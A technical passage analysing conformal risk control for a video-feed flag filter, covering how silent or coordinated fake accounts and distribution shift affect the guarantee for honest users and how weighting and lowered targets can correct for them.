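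Coordinated accounts can flag heavily and still have a low $r_F$. If they all flag a kind of video that the predictor already rates as very unsafe for them, the filter removes those videos before it reaches the chosen threshold, so the accounts have no risk at that threshold. They then affect the bound as accounts that never flag would, and honest users' risk can rise above α.

A different comparison supports De Toni and colleagues' claim. If the same accounts stay in the calibration set and add flags to the ones they would have given anyway, none of their losses can fall. The threshold can then only stay the same or become stricter, so honest users' risk cannot rise. Adding new accounts with a risk below α can raise that risk, as can replacing sincere flags with fewer or less durable ones.

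The earlier remedy for losses that rise with λ, which takes the maximum over all stricter thresholds, gives hostile accounts more power. Five fake accounts that each flagged only the video predicted to be safest could use up the running example's allowance of 5. Without the remedy, the same five flags would add 0.25 at the start, and more only as the lists shrank. The attackers would have to know or guess which video the predictor rates as safest, but they wouldn't need to flag at a suspicious rate.

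### Silent accounts

If the fake accounts never flag, $r_F$ is zero and the corrected bound becomes roughly α/(1 − β). Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) proved the corresponding result for conformal prediction in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. If a share β of independent calibration points comes from arbitrary other distributions, the error rate for clean test points is at most α/(1 − β). This bound holds however the fake accounts behave, because never flagging is the behaviour that weakens the guarantee most.

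With 400 silent accounts among the 4,000 in the running example, the bound on honest users' risk is 6/3,601, or about 0.00167, which is 11% above α. The published theorem would still give 0.0015. At a fake share of 5%, close to Meta's estimate, the bound would be about 0.00158. Silent accounts therefore weaken the guarantee only slightly unless they are very common.

The extra risk may not show up with 4,000 calibration users, because silent accounts first use up the slack from the allowance for the unseen test user. The honest calibration users' average loss at the chosen threshold shows the effect and is a reasonable guide to their later risk.

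| Calibration accounts | Silent accounts | Allowed sum of losses | Average over honest calibration users | Upper bound on honest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0 | 5 | 0.00125 | 0.00150 |
| 4,000 | 400 | 5 | 0.00139 | 0.00167 |
| 400,000 | 0 | 599 | 0.00150 | 0.00150 |
| 400,000 | 40,000 | 599 | 0.00166 | 0.00167 |

In both cases, the 10% of silent accounts raise the honest average by about 11%. With 4,000 accounts, the average starts at 0.00125 and stays below α, but with 400,000 it starts almost exactly at α, so the increase pushes it above α and the guarantee fails.

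The slack offsets a fixed number of silent accounts, whatever the size of the calibration set. Each silent account raises the permitted sum of the other losses by α, and the allowance lowers it by B. The honest calibration average therefore stays at or below α as long as K is at most B/α − 1, which is 665 accounts in the running example. That is a sixth of a calibration set of 4,000 but less than 0.2% of one with 400,000. A platform that enlarges its calibration set to get closer to α therefore also reduces the share of silent accounts it can tolerate.

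Clarkson and colleagues found a result of the same form. Contamination is certain to push clean coverage below the target only if the contaminated points are easier than the clean ones by a margin of about 1/K. For silent accounts, the difference in risk is the honest users' risk, about 0.0015 here. This is below the required margin of 0.0025 for 400 accounts but well above the 0.000025 required for 40,000. If the contaminated points are harder, by any margin, the guarantee for clean points holds at any level of contamination.

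Their simulation shows this reversal for an ordinary regression. They fitted a linear model to 1,000 points, some with a different level of noise, tested it on 1,000 clean points, and repeated the experiment 100 times for each setting. As the contaminating noise increased, coverage switched from too low to too high when that noise was about as large as the clean noise. In a feed, silent accounts correspond to points with unusually little noise, and heavy flaggers to points with a lot.

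The slack doesn't protect every calibration set either. If flags are independent, adding 400 silent accounts raises the share of calibration draws in which the realised risk exceeds 0.0015 from a few per cent to about a fifth, even though the average risk stays below α.

A simple correction is to calibrate at α(1 − β) instead of α, which *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (2026) credits to earlier work. With a 10% fake share, the new level is 0.00135 and the allowed sum falls from 5 to 4.4, or 88 flags. This restores the honest users' bound to 0.0015. The platform needs only an upper limit on the share of fake accounts, not a list of them. If the fake accounts produce many flags, the correction makes an already strict filter slightly stricter.

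### Real people who never flag

The same formula applies to real people who never flag, although the platform wants to protect them too. They were about 71% of users in the Kuaishou sample. If a platform calibrates on everyone, they correspond to the silent fakes above, and people who flag correspond to the honest users. The bound for people who flag is then α/0.29, or about 3.4 times α.

How much this matters depends on how the platform chose α. Suppose, as before, that people who flag have an unfiltered risk of 0.002 and the average over everyone is 0.00058. If the platform fixes α at 0.0015, the average is already below it, so the filter removes nothing and people who flag still face a risk of 0.002. The guarantee holds on average over all real users, but those who asked for fewer unwanted videos get no benefit from it.

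If the platform instead asks for a 25% cut from the average over everyone, α is 0.000435. Dividing α by 0.29 gives a bound of 0.0015 for people who flag, which is also a 25% cut. Apart from the slack, the two cuts match because silent people lower the starting average and the target in the same proportion.

A percentage target corrects for silent fake accounts in the same way. With 400 of them in the running example, the unfiltered average over all accounts is 0.0018, and a 25% cut gives 0.00135, which is exactly the corrected level. Strictly speaking, the platform should estimate the unfiltered average on a separate sample, because the theorem applies to an α fixed in advance.

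But a percentage target also gives coordinated accounts a way to loosen the filter. Suppose 40 fake accounts have an unfiltered risk of 0.1. They raise the unfiltered average from 0.002 to about 0.003, so a 25% cut now gives an α of about 0.0022. If the filter removes the videos they flagged before it removes many that honest users flagged, the fake accounts' risk disappears and the filter meets the target almost at once. Honest users could then keep nearly all of their original risk of 0.002. If the filter removes none of the videos the fake accounts flagged, the bound for honest users is about 0.00125, so the unwanted extra filtering is milder than under a fixed α. A platform can avoid inflating its target by fixing α from an older sample, but it then loses the automatic correction for silent accounts.

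The 2025 test results of De Toni and colleagues cover only people who flag, because the researchers excluded everyone else. A live platform can't easily limit its guarantee to this group, because it doesn't know whether a new user will ever flag. At lower levels of α, users who flagged less than 0.1% of their videos got a larger reduction than heavier flaggers, and the researchers concluded that the filter could have protected these light flaggers with fewer changes to their feeds.

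### Keeping, verifying or screening accounts

A platform can calibrate on all accounts, on verified accounts only, or on the accounts left after it removes suspected fakes.

The case for screening is strongest when fake accounts flag a lot. In the running example, 40 fake accounts can force a 75% cut on honest users who were promised a 25% cut, and most of the extra filtering removes videos that nobody would have flagged. If the platform could identify all the fake accounts and remove only those, the honest calibration users would be exchangeable with the honest test user, and the ordinary guarantee would apply at α. Clarkson and colleagues say the same about contaminated data in general, but realistically assume that nobody knows which data points are clean.

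The case against screening is that it also removes real people, and the ones it removes may flag more than others. De Toni and colleagues' assumption that platforms would remove very heavy reporters describes such a screen. Suppose it eliminates every fake account but also drops 1% of honest users, whose risk is 0.1. The calibrated threshold keeps the risk of the other 99% at or below α, but the platform still serves the 1% it dropped. The bound for all honest users is

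$$0.99\,\alpha+0.01\times 0.1\;=\;0.99\,\alpha+0.001\;\approx\;0.0025 .$$

This is two-thirds above the promised 0.0015. It is also above the running example's unfiltered risk of 0.002, so the real risk in that example could not get that high. If the dropped users' risk is 0.1 without a filter, they account for half of all the risk, and the other honest users average only 0.00101. That is low enough to pass the rule with no filtering. Honest users' average risk would therefore stay at 0.002, because the platform had removed the people whose flags showed that a reduction was needed.

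A more precise screen does less damage. Dropping a share $d$ of honest users with risk $r_D$ changes the bound by $d(r_D − α)$. If the platform removes 40 fake accounts with the 91% precision that Meta reports for its enforcement on Facebook, it also drops about four honest users, or 0.1% of them. The 1% in the previous example amounts to one honest user lost for each fake account. Even if all four honest users have a risk of 0.1, the bound rises only from 0.0015 to about 0.0016. Nothing is lost on average if the screen's mistakes are unrelated to flagging, as when it relies on shared devices and honest people who share a device flag as much as others. A screen that uses the flagging rate itself is much more dangerous.

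Using only verified accounts avoids most fakes, but the people who verify may not resemble those who don't. Suppose a fifth of honest users are verified, with an unfiltered risk of 0.0012, and the others have a risk of 0.0022. The verified users are already below α, so the filter removes nothing and the average over all honest users stays at 0.002, which is above α. If verified users instead have a risk of 0.004 and the others 0.0015, the average is again 0.002, but the filter must cut the verified users' risk by more than 60%. With the same proportional cut for everyone else, the average over all honest users would be about 0.00075, half of α. The platform therefore can't predict the direction of the error unless it knows how much unverified honest users flag, which is hard to measure because their accounts are mixed with the fakes.

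| Calibration policy | Honest risk may exceed α when | The filter is too strict when |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | fake accounts have a risk below α, as silent ones do | fake accounts have a risk above α |
| Verified accounts only | unverified honest users have a higher risk than verified ones | unverified honest users have a lower risk |
| Suspects removed | the screen drops honest users who flag a lot, or misses silent fakes | the screen drops honest users who rarely flag, or misses heavy-flagging fakes |

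When a platform keeps all accounts, the honest bound can exceed α by at most αβ/(1 − β), which is about 0.00008 at a fake share of 5%. If a screen wrongly drops 0.1% of honest users, the bound can in principle rise by almost 0.001, because each of those users could have a risk as high as 1. Keeping all accounts is therefore the safest policy for a platform that mainly wants to avoid exceeding α, especially with the correction for the fake share. However, it can cause excessive filtering, which has no comparable limit, because determined people with a few accounts can push the honest bound close to zero.

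A platform could also remove only the suspects who never flag and keep those who do. Removing an account with no losses leaves the sum unchanged and lowers the limit on it, so the threshold can only become stricter, even if the account belonged to a real person. The policy corrects for silent fakes without risking the loss of honest heavy flaggers, but it does nothing about hostile flagging. Another drawback is that the limit would fall sharply on a platform where most real people are silent. If 2,840 of the 4,000 calibration accounts were silent and the platform removed them all, the limit at α = 0.0015 would fall from 5 to 0.74, or 14 flags.

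### When the fake share changes after calibration

The argument for using all accounts assumes that the platform will serve the same mixture of accounts it calibrated on. This may stop being true soon after calibration, because platforms keep removing fake accounts and new ones keep appearing. The change affects the average over all accounts but not the honest bound, which depends on how many fake accounts were in the calibration set and how they flagged.

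The 40 accounts with a risk of 0.1 made up 1% of the calibration set. If fake accounts are also 1% of the accounts served, a bound of 0.000505 for honest users and a risk of 0.1 for the fakes average out to 0.0015, the promised limit. If the fake share grows to 5% and behavior stays the same, the average over all accounts can reach about 0.0055. An auditor who saw only this average would report a serious breach, although no honest user's feed had changed. If the platform removes all the fake accounts, the average falls to at most 0.000505, and the filter is far stricter than honest users need.

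Silent accounts have the opposite effect. If they make up 10% of both groups, the average over all accounts is at most 0.0015. If the platform then deletes them, the bound on the average rises to 0.00167, although again nothing has changed for honest users. Deleting fake accounts removes their influence on the filter only if the platform recalibrates without them.

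## Proofs that bound the gap when the shift is not known in detail

The corrected bound for honest users relies on knowing how calibration and test users differ, namely that some calibration accounts are fake and the test user is honest. A platform often knows less. It may expect next month's users to differ from this month's without knowing who will join or how they will flag. Several proofs cover this situation using only one number that measures how far apart the two groups are.

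The choice of shift measure greatly affects the bound for rare events such as flags. In the running example, if 10% of calibration accounts are fake, the upper bound on honest users' risk is 0.1015 using total variation distance and 0.00167 using the likelihood ratio.

### A bound from the distance between the groups

P is the distribution of calibration users, and Q′ is the distribution of test users. If newcomers make up 30% of P and 35% of Q′, the two distributions differ by 0.05 on the event that a user is a newcomer. The total variation distance, TV(P, Q′), lies between 0 and 1 and is the largest such difference over all events, including events that involve flags.

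If the platform draws its calibration users independently from P, and the test user independently from Q′, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q'}\big[L(\hat\lambda)\big]\;\le\;\alpha+B\cdot \mathrm{TV}(P,Q').$$

*C-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training language models, uses a coupling to prove the version of this bound for conformal prediction, and the argument carries over to risk. The test user can always be paired with a twin drawn from P so that the two are identical except with probability TV(P, Q′). The twin is exchangeable with the calibration users, so its expected risk is at most α. The test user's loss equals the twin's when they are identical and is at most B higher when they differ, so on average it is at most B · TV(P, Q′) higher. The pairing does not change the threshold, because the platform computed it without the test user.

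When 10% of calibration accounts are fake, we can construct the pairing by drawing an account from the calibration population and using it as the test user if it is honest. If it is fake, we use a randomly chosen honest user instead. The paired accounts differ at most 10% of the time, so the distance is at most 0.1 and the bound is 0.0015 + 0.1 = 0.1015. This is 68 times the nominal risk and about 50 times the risk with no filter.

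*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) contains a theorem of the same form, in which a shift of at most ρ adds ρ to the permitted error rate. It also bounds the error rate for one particular calibration set, where the shift again adds ρ, in addition to a margin for sampling error.

### Why some published bounds are larger

Angelopoulos and colleagues published a weaker bound in *Conformal Risk Control*. Their Proposition 4 adds up the distance between each calibration user and the test user:

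$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{Q+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\;\le\;\alpha+B\sum_{i=1}^{Q}\mathrm{TV}(Z_i,Z_{Q+1}),$$

where $Z_i$ stands for everything about user i, including their flags. For 4,000 calibration users at a distance of 0.1 each, the sum is 400. Since no risk can exceed 1, the bound says nothing once the number of users times the distance reaches 1, which for 4,000 users happens at a distance of 0.00025. Collecting more calibration data makes it worse.

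The sum arises because the proof replaces all Q calibration users with draws from the test distribution and adds a term to the bound for each replacement. The twin argument replaces only the test user, but the longer proof is more general because it allows each calibration user to come from a different distribution, as when a platform pools several months of data.

The proposition is stated for any sequence of random variables, but adding the distances in this way requires independent users. For example, suppose α is 0.2, each user's loss at λ = 0.5 is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the nine calibration accounts always act in unison. If they flag nothing, the rule accepts λ = 0.5, and an independent test user has an expected risk of 0.5. If they flag everything, the rule moves to the strictest threshold, where the risk is zero. The overall expected risk is 0.25, which exceeds α even though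 each account on its own has the same distribution as the test user and every distance is therefore zero. A random sample from a large platform avoids this problem because the platform draws the accounts separately, even if some of them follow a common plan.

### Weighting the calibration users

Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, replaced the sum with a weighted average. They extended a result for prediction sets from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* to any bounded loss that falls as λ rises. The platform gives each calibration user a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, fixed before it sees the data, and takes the smallest λ that satisfies

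$$\frac{w_1L_1(\lambda)+\dots+w_QL_Q(\lambda)+B}{w_1+\dots+w_Q+1}\;\le\;\alpha .$$

With all weights equal to 1, this is the ordinary rule. For losses between 0 and B, the theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{Q+1}(\hat\lambda)\big]\;\le\;\alpha+B\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{\sum_i w_i+1},$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between the full sequence of users and the same sequence with user i and the test user swapped. For independent users, $d_i$ is at most twice the distance between those two users. The factor of two isn't always needed. With 10% fake accounts, a swap matters only if the calibration account is fake, so $d_i$ is at most 0.1 and the theorem gives 0.1015, the same as the twin argument.

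Giving less weight to users who are far from the test user reduces the extra term. Reducing it as far as possible would give every calibration user a weight of zero and leave the rule with no data. Farinhas and colleagues therefore add a reward for spreading the weights evenly, measured by their entropy. The resulting weights fall exponentially with the distance $d_i$, and a temperature parameter controls how evenly they are spread. The printed formula multiplies the distance by the temperature, but the objective they minimise implies division. If users drift away at a steady rate over time, each observation's weight is a fixed fraction of the next newer one's.

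They compared this method with the ordinary rule on synthetic labelling tasks with sudden and gradual shifts, on electricity usage, and on question answering. They reported that it was useful on both synthetic and real data. In the synthetic tasks, they gave each data point 99% of the weight of the next newer one.

Those weights would not work for the feed. However many users the platform has, weights that shrink by 1% at each step sum to at most 99, so the allowance for the unseen user is at least 1/100, more than six times the α of 0.0015. To keep the allowance below α, each user's weight would have to be more than 99.85% of the next newer user's.

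Weights fixed in advance don't help against fake accounts either. The platform cannot tell which accounts are fake, so every account in its random sample is at the same distance from an honest test user. Lowering all the weights together only makes the allowance larger.

### Counting only increases in risk

Total variation distance counts every difference between the groups, even if it has nothing to do with flags or makes the test users safer. Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, use a one-sided distance that counts only harmful differences. They study language models that solve maths problems and withhold answers when a measure of uncertainty exceeds a cutoff. Translated to the feed, their bound is

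$$\mathbb{E}_{Q'}\big[L(\hat\lambda)\big]\;\le\;\alpha+\max_{\lambda}\big\{R_{Q'}(\lambda)-R_P(\lambda)\big\},$$

where $R_P(\lambda)$ and $R_{Q'}(\lambda)$ are the average risks of the two groups at a fixed threshold. The proof is short. At any threshold, the test group's risk exceeds the calibration group's by no more than the maximum, so this is also true on average over the thresholds that calibration might choose.

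If the fake accounts, which make up 10% of the calibration group, are silent, the group's risk is 90% of the honest users' risk at every threshold. The gap is largest without a filter, at 0.0020 − 0.0018 = 0.0002, so the bound is 0.0017. If the fake accounts have a higher risk than honest users at every threshold, the honest users' risk never exceeds the calibration group's, and the bound is α.

Chen and Li also applied cutoffs from one set of problems to a harder set, with a target of at most 6.5% wrong submissions. For the smaller of their two models, the cutoffs let through every valid answer on both sets. Wrong submissions rose from 5.0% to 9.8% under a short limit on output length and from 6.3% to 12.8% under a longer one. Adding these increases to the target gives bounds of 11.3% and 13.0%. Both observed rates are within these bounds, the second by only 0.2 percentage points.

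### A bound from the likelihood ratio

Suppose that no kind of user is more than M times as common among test users as among calibration users. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the test risk can be written as a calibration average in which each user's loss is multiplied by their likelihood ratio, w. Since w is never above M and losses are never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q'}\big[L(\hat\lambda)\big]\;=\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[w\,L(\hat\lambda)\big]\;\le\;M\,\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[L(\hat\lambda)\big]\;\le\;M\alpha .$$

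If 10% of calibration accounts are fake and every test user is honest, each kind of honest user is at most 1/0.9 times as common in the test group as in the calibration group. So M is 1.11 and the bound is 0.00167, which matches the mixture formula for silent accounts.

| Measure of shift | Value for 10% silent fake accounts | Bound on honest users' risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of distances over 4,000 users | 400 | No information |
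| Single distance | 0.1 | 0.1015 |
| One-sided distance | 0.0002 | 0.0017 |
| Largest likelihood ratio | 1.11 | 0.00167 |

The single distance gives such a high bound because it doesn't identify which users have changed. A distance of 0.1 allows a test group in which 10% of users are of a kind new to the platform and flag all twenty of their videos. The ratio rules this out, because every kind of test user must already be in the calibration population in reasonable numbers. If those users flagged everything, their flags would have tightened the threshold.

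The distance bound also adds a fixed amount to the limit, whatever α is. A distance of 0.01 would raise a limit of 0.1 to 0.11, which many applications could tolerate. The same distance raises the feed's limit from 0.0015 to 0.0115, nearly eightfold. The ratio bound raises both limits by the same percentage.

### When the ratio is infinite

The ratio bound fails if the test group includes any kind of user who could not have been in the calibration set. In the earlier example, the platform calibrates only on accounts more than a year old. If 1% of the users it serves have newer accounts with flagging habits that no older account shares, M is infinite, but the distance is at most 0.01 and still gives a bound of 0.0115. This bound can't be improved much without more information, because the users with newer accounts might flag everything they see.

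Both bounds depend on how users' losses change with the threshold. If new accounts flag in the same way as old ones, their absence from the calibration set does no harm, and M can still be 1.

A platform can also combine the two measures. Choose any M of at least 1, and let ε be the share of the test group left over after each kind of user has been counted up to M times its share of the calibration group. The counted users contribute at most Mα and the others at most Bε, so the risk is at most

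$$M\alpha+B\varepsilon .$$

With M = 1, the leftover share is the total variation distance, and the formula becomes the distance bound. If M is the largest likelihood ratio, nothing is left over and the formula becomes the ratio bound. Values of M in between can give a much tighter bound than either. For example, if 0.01% of test users are of a new kind and every other kind is at most 1.1 times as common as in calibration, the combined bound is 0.00165 + 0.0001 = 0.00175.

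### Lowering the target

A platform can turn each bound into a calibration method by lowering the target in advance. If it knows the distance, it can calibrate at α − B·TV(P, Q′), and if it knows M, it can calibrate at α/M. In both cases the realised risk is at most the original α.

For the feed, subtracting the distance works only for tiny shifts. With 4,000 calibration users, the allowance for the unseen user takes up 0.00025 of the target, which leaves at most 0.00125 for the distance, equivalent to five users in 4,000. Above that, the filter has to remove everything, even if the calibration set has no flags.

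Dividing by M is more practical, as the allowed number of flags shows:

| M | Lowered target | Flags allowed among 4,000 users | Flags allowed among 400,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00150 | 100 | 11,980 |
| 1.11 | 0.00135 | 88 | 10,780 |
| 2 | 0.00075 | 40 | 5,980 |
| 5 | 0.00030 | 4 | 2,380 |
| 6 | 0.00025 | 0 | 1,980 |

Without a filter, there would be 160 flags among 4,000 users and 16,000 among 400,000. At M = 5, the larger calibration set allows about 15% of the original flags, while the smaller one allows 2.5%. Most of that difference comes from the allowance for the unseen user, which doesn't shrink when the target does. Aldirawi and colleagues also warn that large likelihood ratios may require larger calibration sets, even when the platform knows every user's ratio.

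The method also assumes that the users who have become more common are the ones with the highest risk. If M is 2 because silent users have doubled, the risk has probably gone down, but the platform still halves its target.

In *Certify or Refuse* (2026), Liu, Qiao and colleagues studied when a question-answering system can guarantee, after a shift, both that few of its answers are wrong and that it answers at least a stated share of questions. They proved that when only a cap on the likelihood ratio is known, no procedure can reliably certify both guarantees over all the shifts the cap allows, however much data it has. In 1,024 simulated settings, a worst-case baseline certified none, while a method given the exact ratios certified 583 with no violations. The paper's error rate counts only answered questions, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the feed. But a platform that promised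 to keep a minimum share of videos as well as limiting flags would probably face the same difficulty. Calibrating at α/M protects the risk guarantee by removing more videos, and the proof doesn't limit how many.

### Calibrating for the worst nearby distribution

A more general approach is to choose a threshold that works for the worst of the test distributions that the platform considers plausible. These are usually all the distributions within some distance of the calibration data.

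*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this for prediction sets, using f-divergences. An f-divergence is the calibration average of a convex function of the likelihood ratio, where the function equals zero when the ratio is 1. Different functions penalise large ratios to different degrees. Total variation distance is one f-divergence, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives a simple correction for it. If an event has probability p under the calibration distribution, its lowest probability under any distribution within distance r is p − r, or zero if that is negative. Worst-case calibration for total variation therefore means subtracting the distance from the target.

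Another member, the chi-square divergence, is the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. For the average risk, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a bound of $\alpha+\sqrt{B\alpha\chi^2}$. With 10% fake accounts, the ratio is 1.11 for honest users and 0 for fake ones, so the divergence is 0.111 and the bound is 0.0144. This is a seventh of the distance bound but almost nine times the ratio bound. The chi-square bound shrinks as α falls, but only with the square root of α.

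*Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) states explicitly that this approach requires every kind of test user to have had some chance of appearing in the calibration set. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) avoids that restriction. Its set of plausible distributions allows up to a share ρ of the test users to change in any way and the scores of the others to move by at most ε. Setting ε to zero gives total variation distance, and setting ρ to zero gives a version of Wasserstein distance, which measures how far scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

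Their method controls the probability of an error, so applying it to the feed requires a slightly different promise. Suppose a platform doesn't refill lists and wants at most 3% of users to see any flagged video. In the running example, 4% of users see one without a filter if each of the 160 flags is in a different list.

The platform first gives each calibration user a score equal to the predicted safety of the safest video the user flagged. A threshold just above this score removes all of the user's flagged videos. Users who flagged nothing get the lowest possible score.

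It then sorts the 4,000 scores. Without any shift, it would set the threshold just above the 3,881st score, so that at most 119 users would still see a flagged video. To allow for 1% of users changing arbitrarily, it aims for 2% instead of 3% and uses the 3,921st score, which leaves at most 79 such users.

Finally, it adds ε. If the 3,921st score is 0.70 and the platform believes that scores could rise by up to 0.02, it sets the threshold just above 0.72.

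In the worst case, every score rises by the full 0.02 and 1% of users flag videos that the predictor scores as perfectly safe. Adding ε cancels the rise and the stricter percentage allows for the 1%, so the total stays within 3%. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that these corrections are exact, because some distribution in the set comes arbitrarily close to requiring them in full. They also report that the method maintained coverage in tests on handwritten digits, general photographs and wildlife-camera images, the last of which involve a real shift.

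The ε part is useful when a platform retrains its flag predictor. If every score changed by 0.001, the old and new scores might have no values in common. The total variation distance would then be 1 and the likelihood ratio infinite, even though raising the threshold by 0.001 would correct for the change. The ρ part has the same weakness as any distance bound, and once ρ reaches 3%, no threshold can meet the guarantee and the filter has to remove everything. For the original guarantee about average risk, the platform would calibrate at α − Bρ and then add ε, so ρ would have to stay below 0.00125.

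### How a platform could learn the size of the shift

All of these methods take the size of the shift as given, but that size depends partly on how future users flag. A platform can compare calibration and test users on features it already sees, such as account age, language and viewing history. The two groups can't be further apart in these features than they are overall, so the comparison gives only a lower bound on the shift, and the platform needs an upper bound. For example, if the test users included hired flaggers with ordinary viewing histories, the two groups could look identical but flag differently. The features give the full distance only if users with the same features flag in the same way in both groups.

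Distances are also hard to measure precisely. If half of the users have a given feature and each group has 4,000 users, the estimated difference in the feature's frequency between the groups has a standard error of about 0.011. That is nine times the largest distance at which the feed could still meet its target, so random noise alone would use up the target.

Measured distances in other fields can be very large. *CRC-Screen* (2026) applied conformal risk control to screening DNA orders for hazardous sequences. The researchers left out one biological family at a time, calibrated on the others, and measured the distance between the two groups' score histograms. The distances ranged from 0.19 to 0.44 and dominated the bound. The researchers describe the histogram distance as a coarse approximation of the quantity in the theorem.

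Past shifts can also help estimate the size of future ones. Cauchois and colleagues developed estimators of how much shift to expect and built prediction sets that allow for that amount. A platform could calibrate on March's users, wait for April's flags, and record how far April's risk exceeded March's at each threshold. This measures the one-sided distance, which requires only averages and is much easier to estimate than total variation. With 4,000 users a month, and about 100 flags in each month's data at the threshold of interest, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.00018, or 12% of α. With 400,000 users, the standard error would be a tenth of that. The platform still could not use this record to predict the effect of a new campaign or a change in the app that made flagging easier.

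The platform can sometimes bound M without seeing any future flags. If a share β of calibration accounts is fake and the honest ones are a fair sample of honest users, M is at most 1/(1 − β). Dividing α by this bound gives α(1 − β), the same lowered target that corrects for silent accounts.

The platform may also know how it sampled its users. Suppose people in one country are 10% of the users it serves but only 5% of the calibration set. They are twice as common at test, so M is 2 if users are otherwise alike within each country. The platform would then have to halve its target for everyone, even though it undersampled only one group and knows by how much. It could avoid this by giving each calibration user from that country twice the weight.

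## Proofs that correct the threshold using knowledge of the test users

Weighted conformal risk control can, for example, count a calibration user twice if people like them are twice as common among test users as among calibration users. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved in 2022 that weighting restores the guarantee under covariate shift, where the mix of users' features changes but people with the same features flag as they did before. These features could include account age, language and viewing history.

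### Weighting users when the mix changes

Write w(x) for the likelihood ratio of users with features x, meaning how many times more common they are among test users than among calibration users. For a test user with features x, the platform takes the smallest λ that satisfies

$$\frac{w(X_1)L_1(\lambda)+\dots+w(X_Q)L_Q(\lambda)+w(x)B}{w(X_1)+\dots+w(X_Q)+w(x)}\;\le\;\alpha .$$

The proof differs from the ordinary one only in the argument about the bag. When the mix has changed, some of the Q + 1 people in the bag are more likely than others to be the test user. A person whose type has become three times as common is three times as likely to be the test user as someone whose type is as common as before. The test user's expected loss is therefore a weighted average of the losses in the bag, and the rule keeps that average at or below α.

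Suppose 10% of calibration users are newcomers with an unfiltered risk of 0.0065, and the rest are established users with an unfiltered risk of 0.0015. The average is 0.002, as before. If newcomers make up 30% of test users, the average rises to 0.003. Newcomers then get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and established users get a weight of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

With 4,000 calibration users, the weighted losses sum to 12 without a filter. The rule allows a sum of 5.2 for an established test user but only 3.0 for a newcomer, because the imaginary loss of the unseen user is now multiplied by that user's weight. The losses are therefore cut by about 56% for established users and 75% for newcomers, although a 50% cut would bring the unfiltered loss of 0.003 down to α. With 400,000 calibration users, this imaginary loss hardly matters and both cuts are close to 50%.

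Because of the allowance, a test user's weight can also be too large for any threshold to pass. If the calibration weights average 1, this happens when the weight exceeds about αQ, which is 6 for 4,000 users. The filter then removes everything from that user's feed, even if nobody in the calibration set flagged anything.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe a version with one threshold for everyone. It multiplies each loss by its weight and replaces B with B times the largest possible weight. It works for any shift with known and bounded ratios. This includes shifts in how people flag, but for those the platform would need ratios for combinations of features and flags.

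### Effective sample size

Unequal weights make the calibration set behave like a smaller one, because a few heavily weighted users have a large influence on the result. The usual measure is Kish's effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{(w_1+\dots+w_Q)^2}{w_1^2+\dots+w_Q^2},$$

which equals Q when all weights are the same. For the 400 newcomers and 3,600 established users above, it is about 2,770. Lou and Luo (2026), in *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, derived this quantity from a Bayesian treatment of the weighted risk. The sum of squared weights also determines the size of the safety correction in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026), which bounds the risk for one particular calibration set under covariate shift.

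For flags, the formula can be too optimistic because it doesn't account for which users produce them. In this example, the newcomers have the largest weights and also flag the most, so they contribute 7.8 of the 12 in the weighted sum. If each flag falls in a different list, the weighted average is only as precise as an average from about 1,800 users drawn directly from the new mix.

### Estimating the weights

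With two known types of user, a platform can find the weights by counting. With many features, it can train a classifier on the features of calibration users and test users to estimate the probability p that a given user belongs to the test group. The weight is p/(1 − p). If the two groups are the same size and the classifier estimates p exactly, newcomers have a p of 0.75 and therefore a weight of 3. Unequal group sizes multiply every weight by the same factor, which cancels in the rule. The platform can calculate the weights before deployment because it doesn't need the test users' flags.

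The formula p/(1 − p) is very sensitive to errors in p when p is close to 1, as it is for types of user who are rare in the calibration set. If the true probability is 99% and the classifier gives 99.9%, the weight is 999 instead of 99. *KMM-CP* (2026) proves that weights from a classifier can be arbitrarily wrong in this way even when the classifier's error is small. It favours kernel mean matching, which chooses weights directly so that the weighted calibration features resemble the test features.

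Angelopoulos and colleagues left a full analysis of estimated weights to later research. Aldirawi and colleagues give a simple bound for a fixed threshold, in which wrong weights change the estimated risk by at most B times their average error. Suppose the platform believes that newcomers will be 25% of test users, but the true share is 30%. It then uses weights of 2.5 and 0.83, whose average error is 0.1. The resulting bound of 0.1 is too large to be useful when α is 0.0015.

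The actual error is much smaller, at 0.00025, because the wrong weights give an estimated unfiltered risk of 0.00275 instead of 0.003. Lou and Luo prove that this error is at most the average weight error times half the largest difference in expected risk between any two types of user. Here the average weight error is 0.1 and the largest difference is 0.005, so the bound is 0.1 × 0.0025 = 0.00025, which equals the actual error. Rough weights are therefore tolerable when all types of user rarely flag, and weight errors between types that flag equally often do no harm.

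Lou and Luo's full bound has two further terms. One is a sampling margin on the order of $1/\sqrt{n_{\text{eff}}}$, about 0.02 here, which is more than ten times α. The other measures how much flagging has changed among people with the same features, and a platform can't estimate it without flags from test users. Lou and Luo also require the platform to estimate the weights using a separate group of users from those whose losses set the threshold.

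The same paper proposes a stricter way to choose the threshold. The platform multiplies each user's weight by a random number, computes the resulting threshold, and repeats this many times. It then picks a threshold strict enough for, say, 95% of the draws. In Lou and Luo's experiments with estimated shifts, a version that ignored the shift missed its target more often as the calibration set grew, because the extra data only produced a more precise estimate of the wrong risk.

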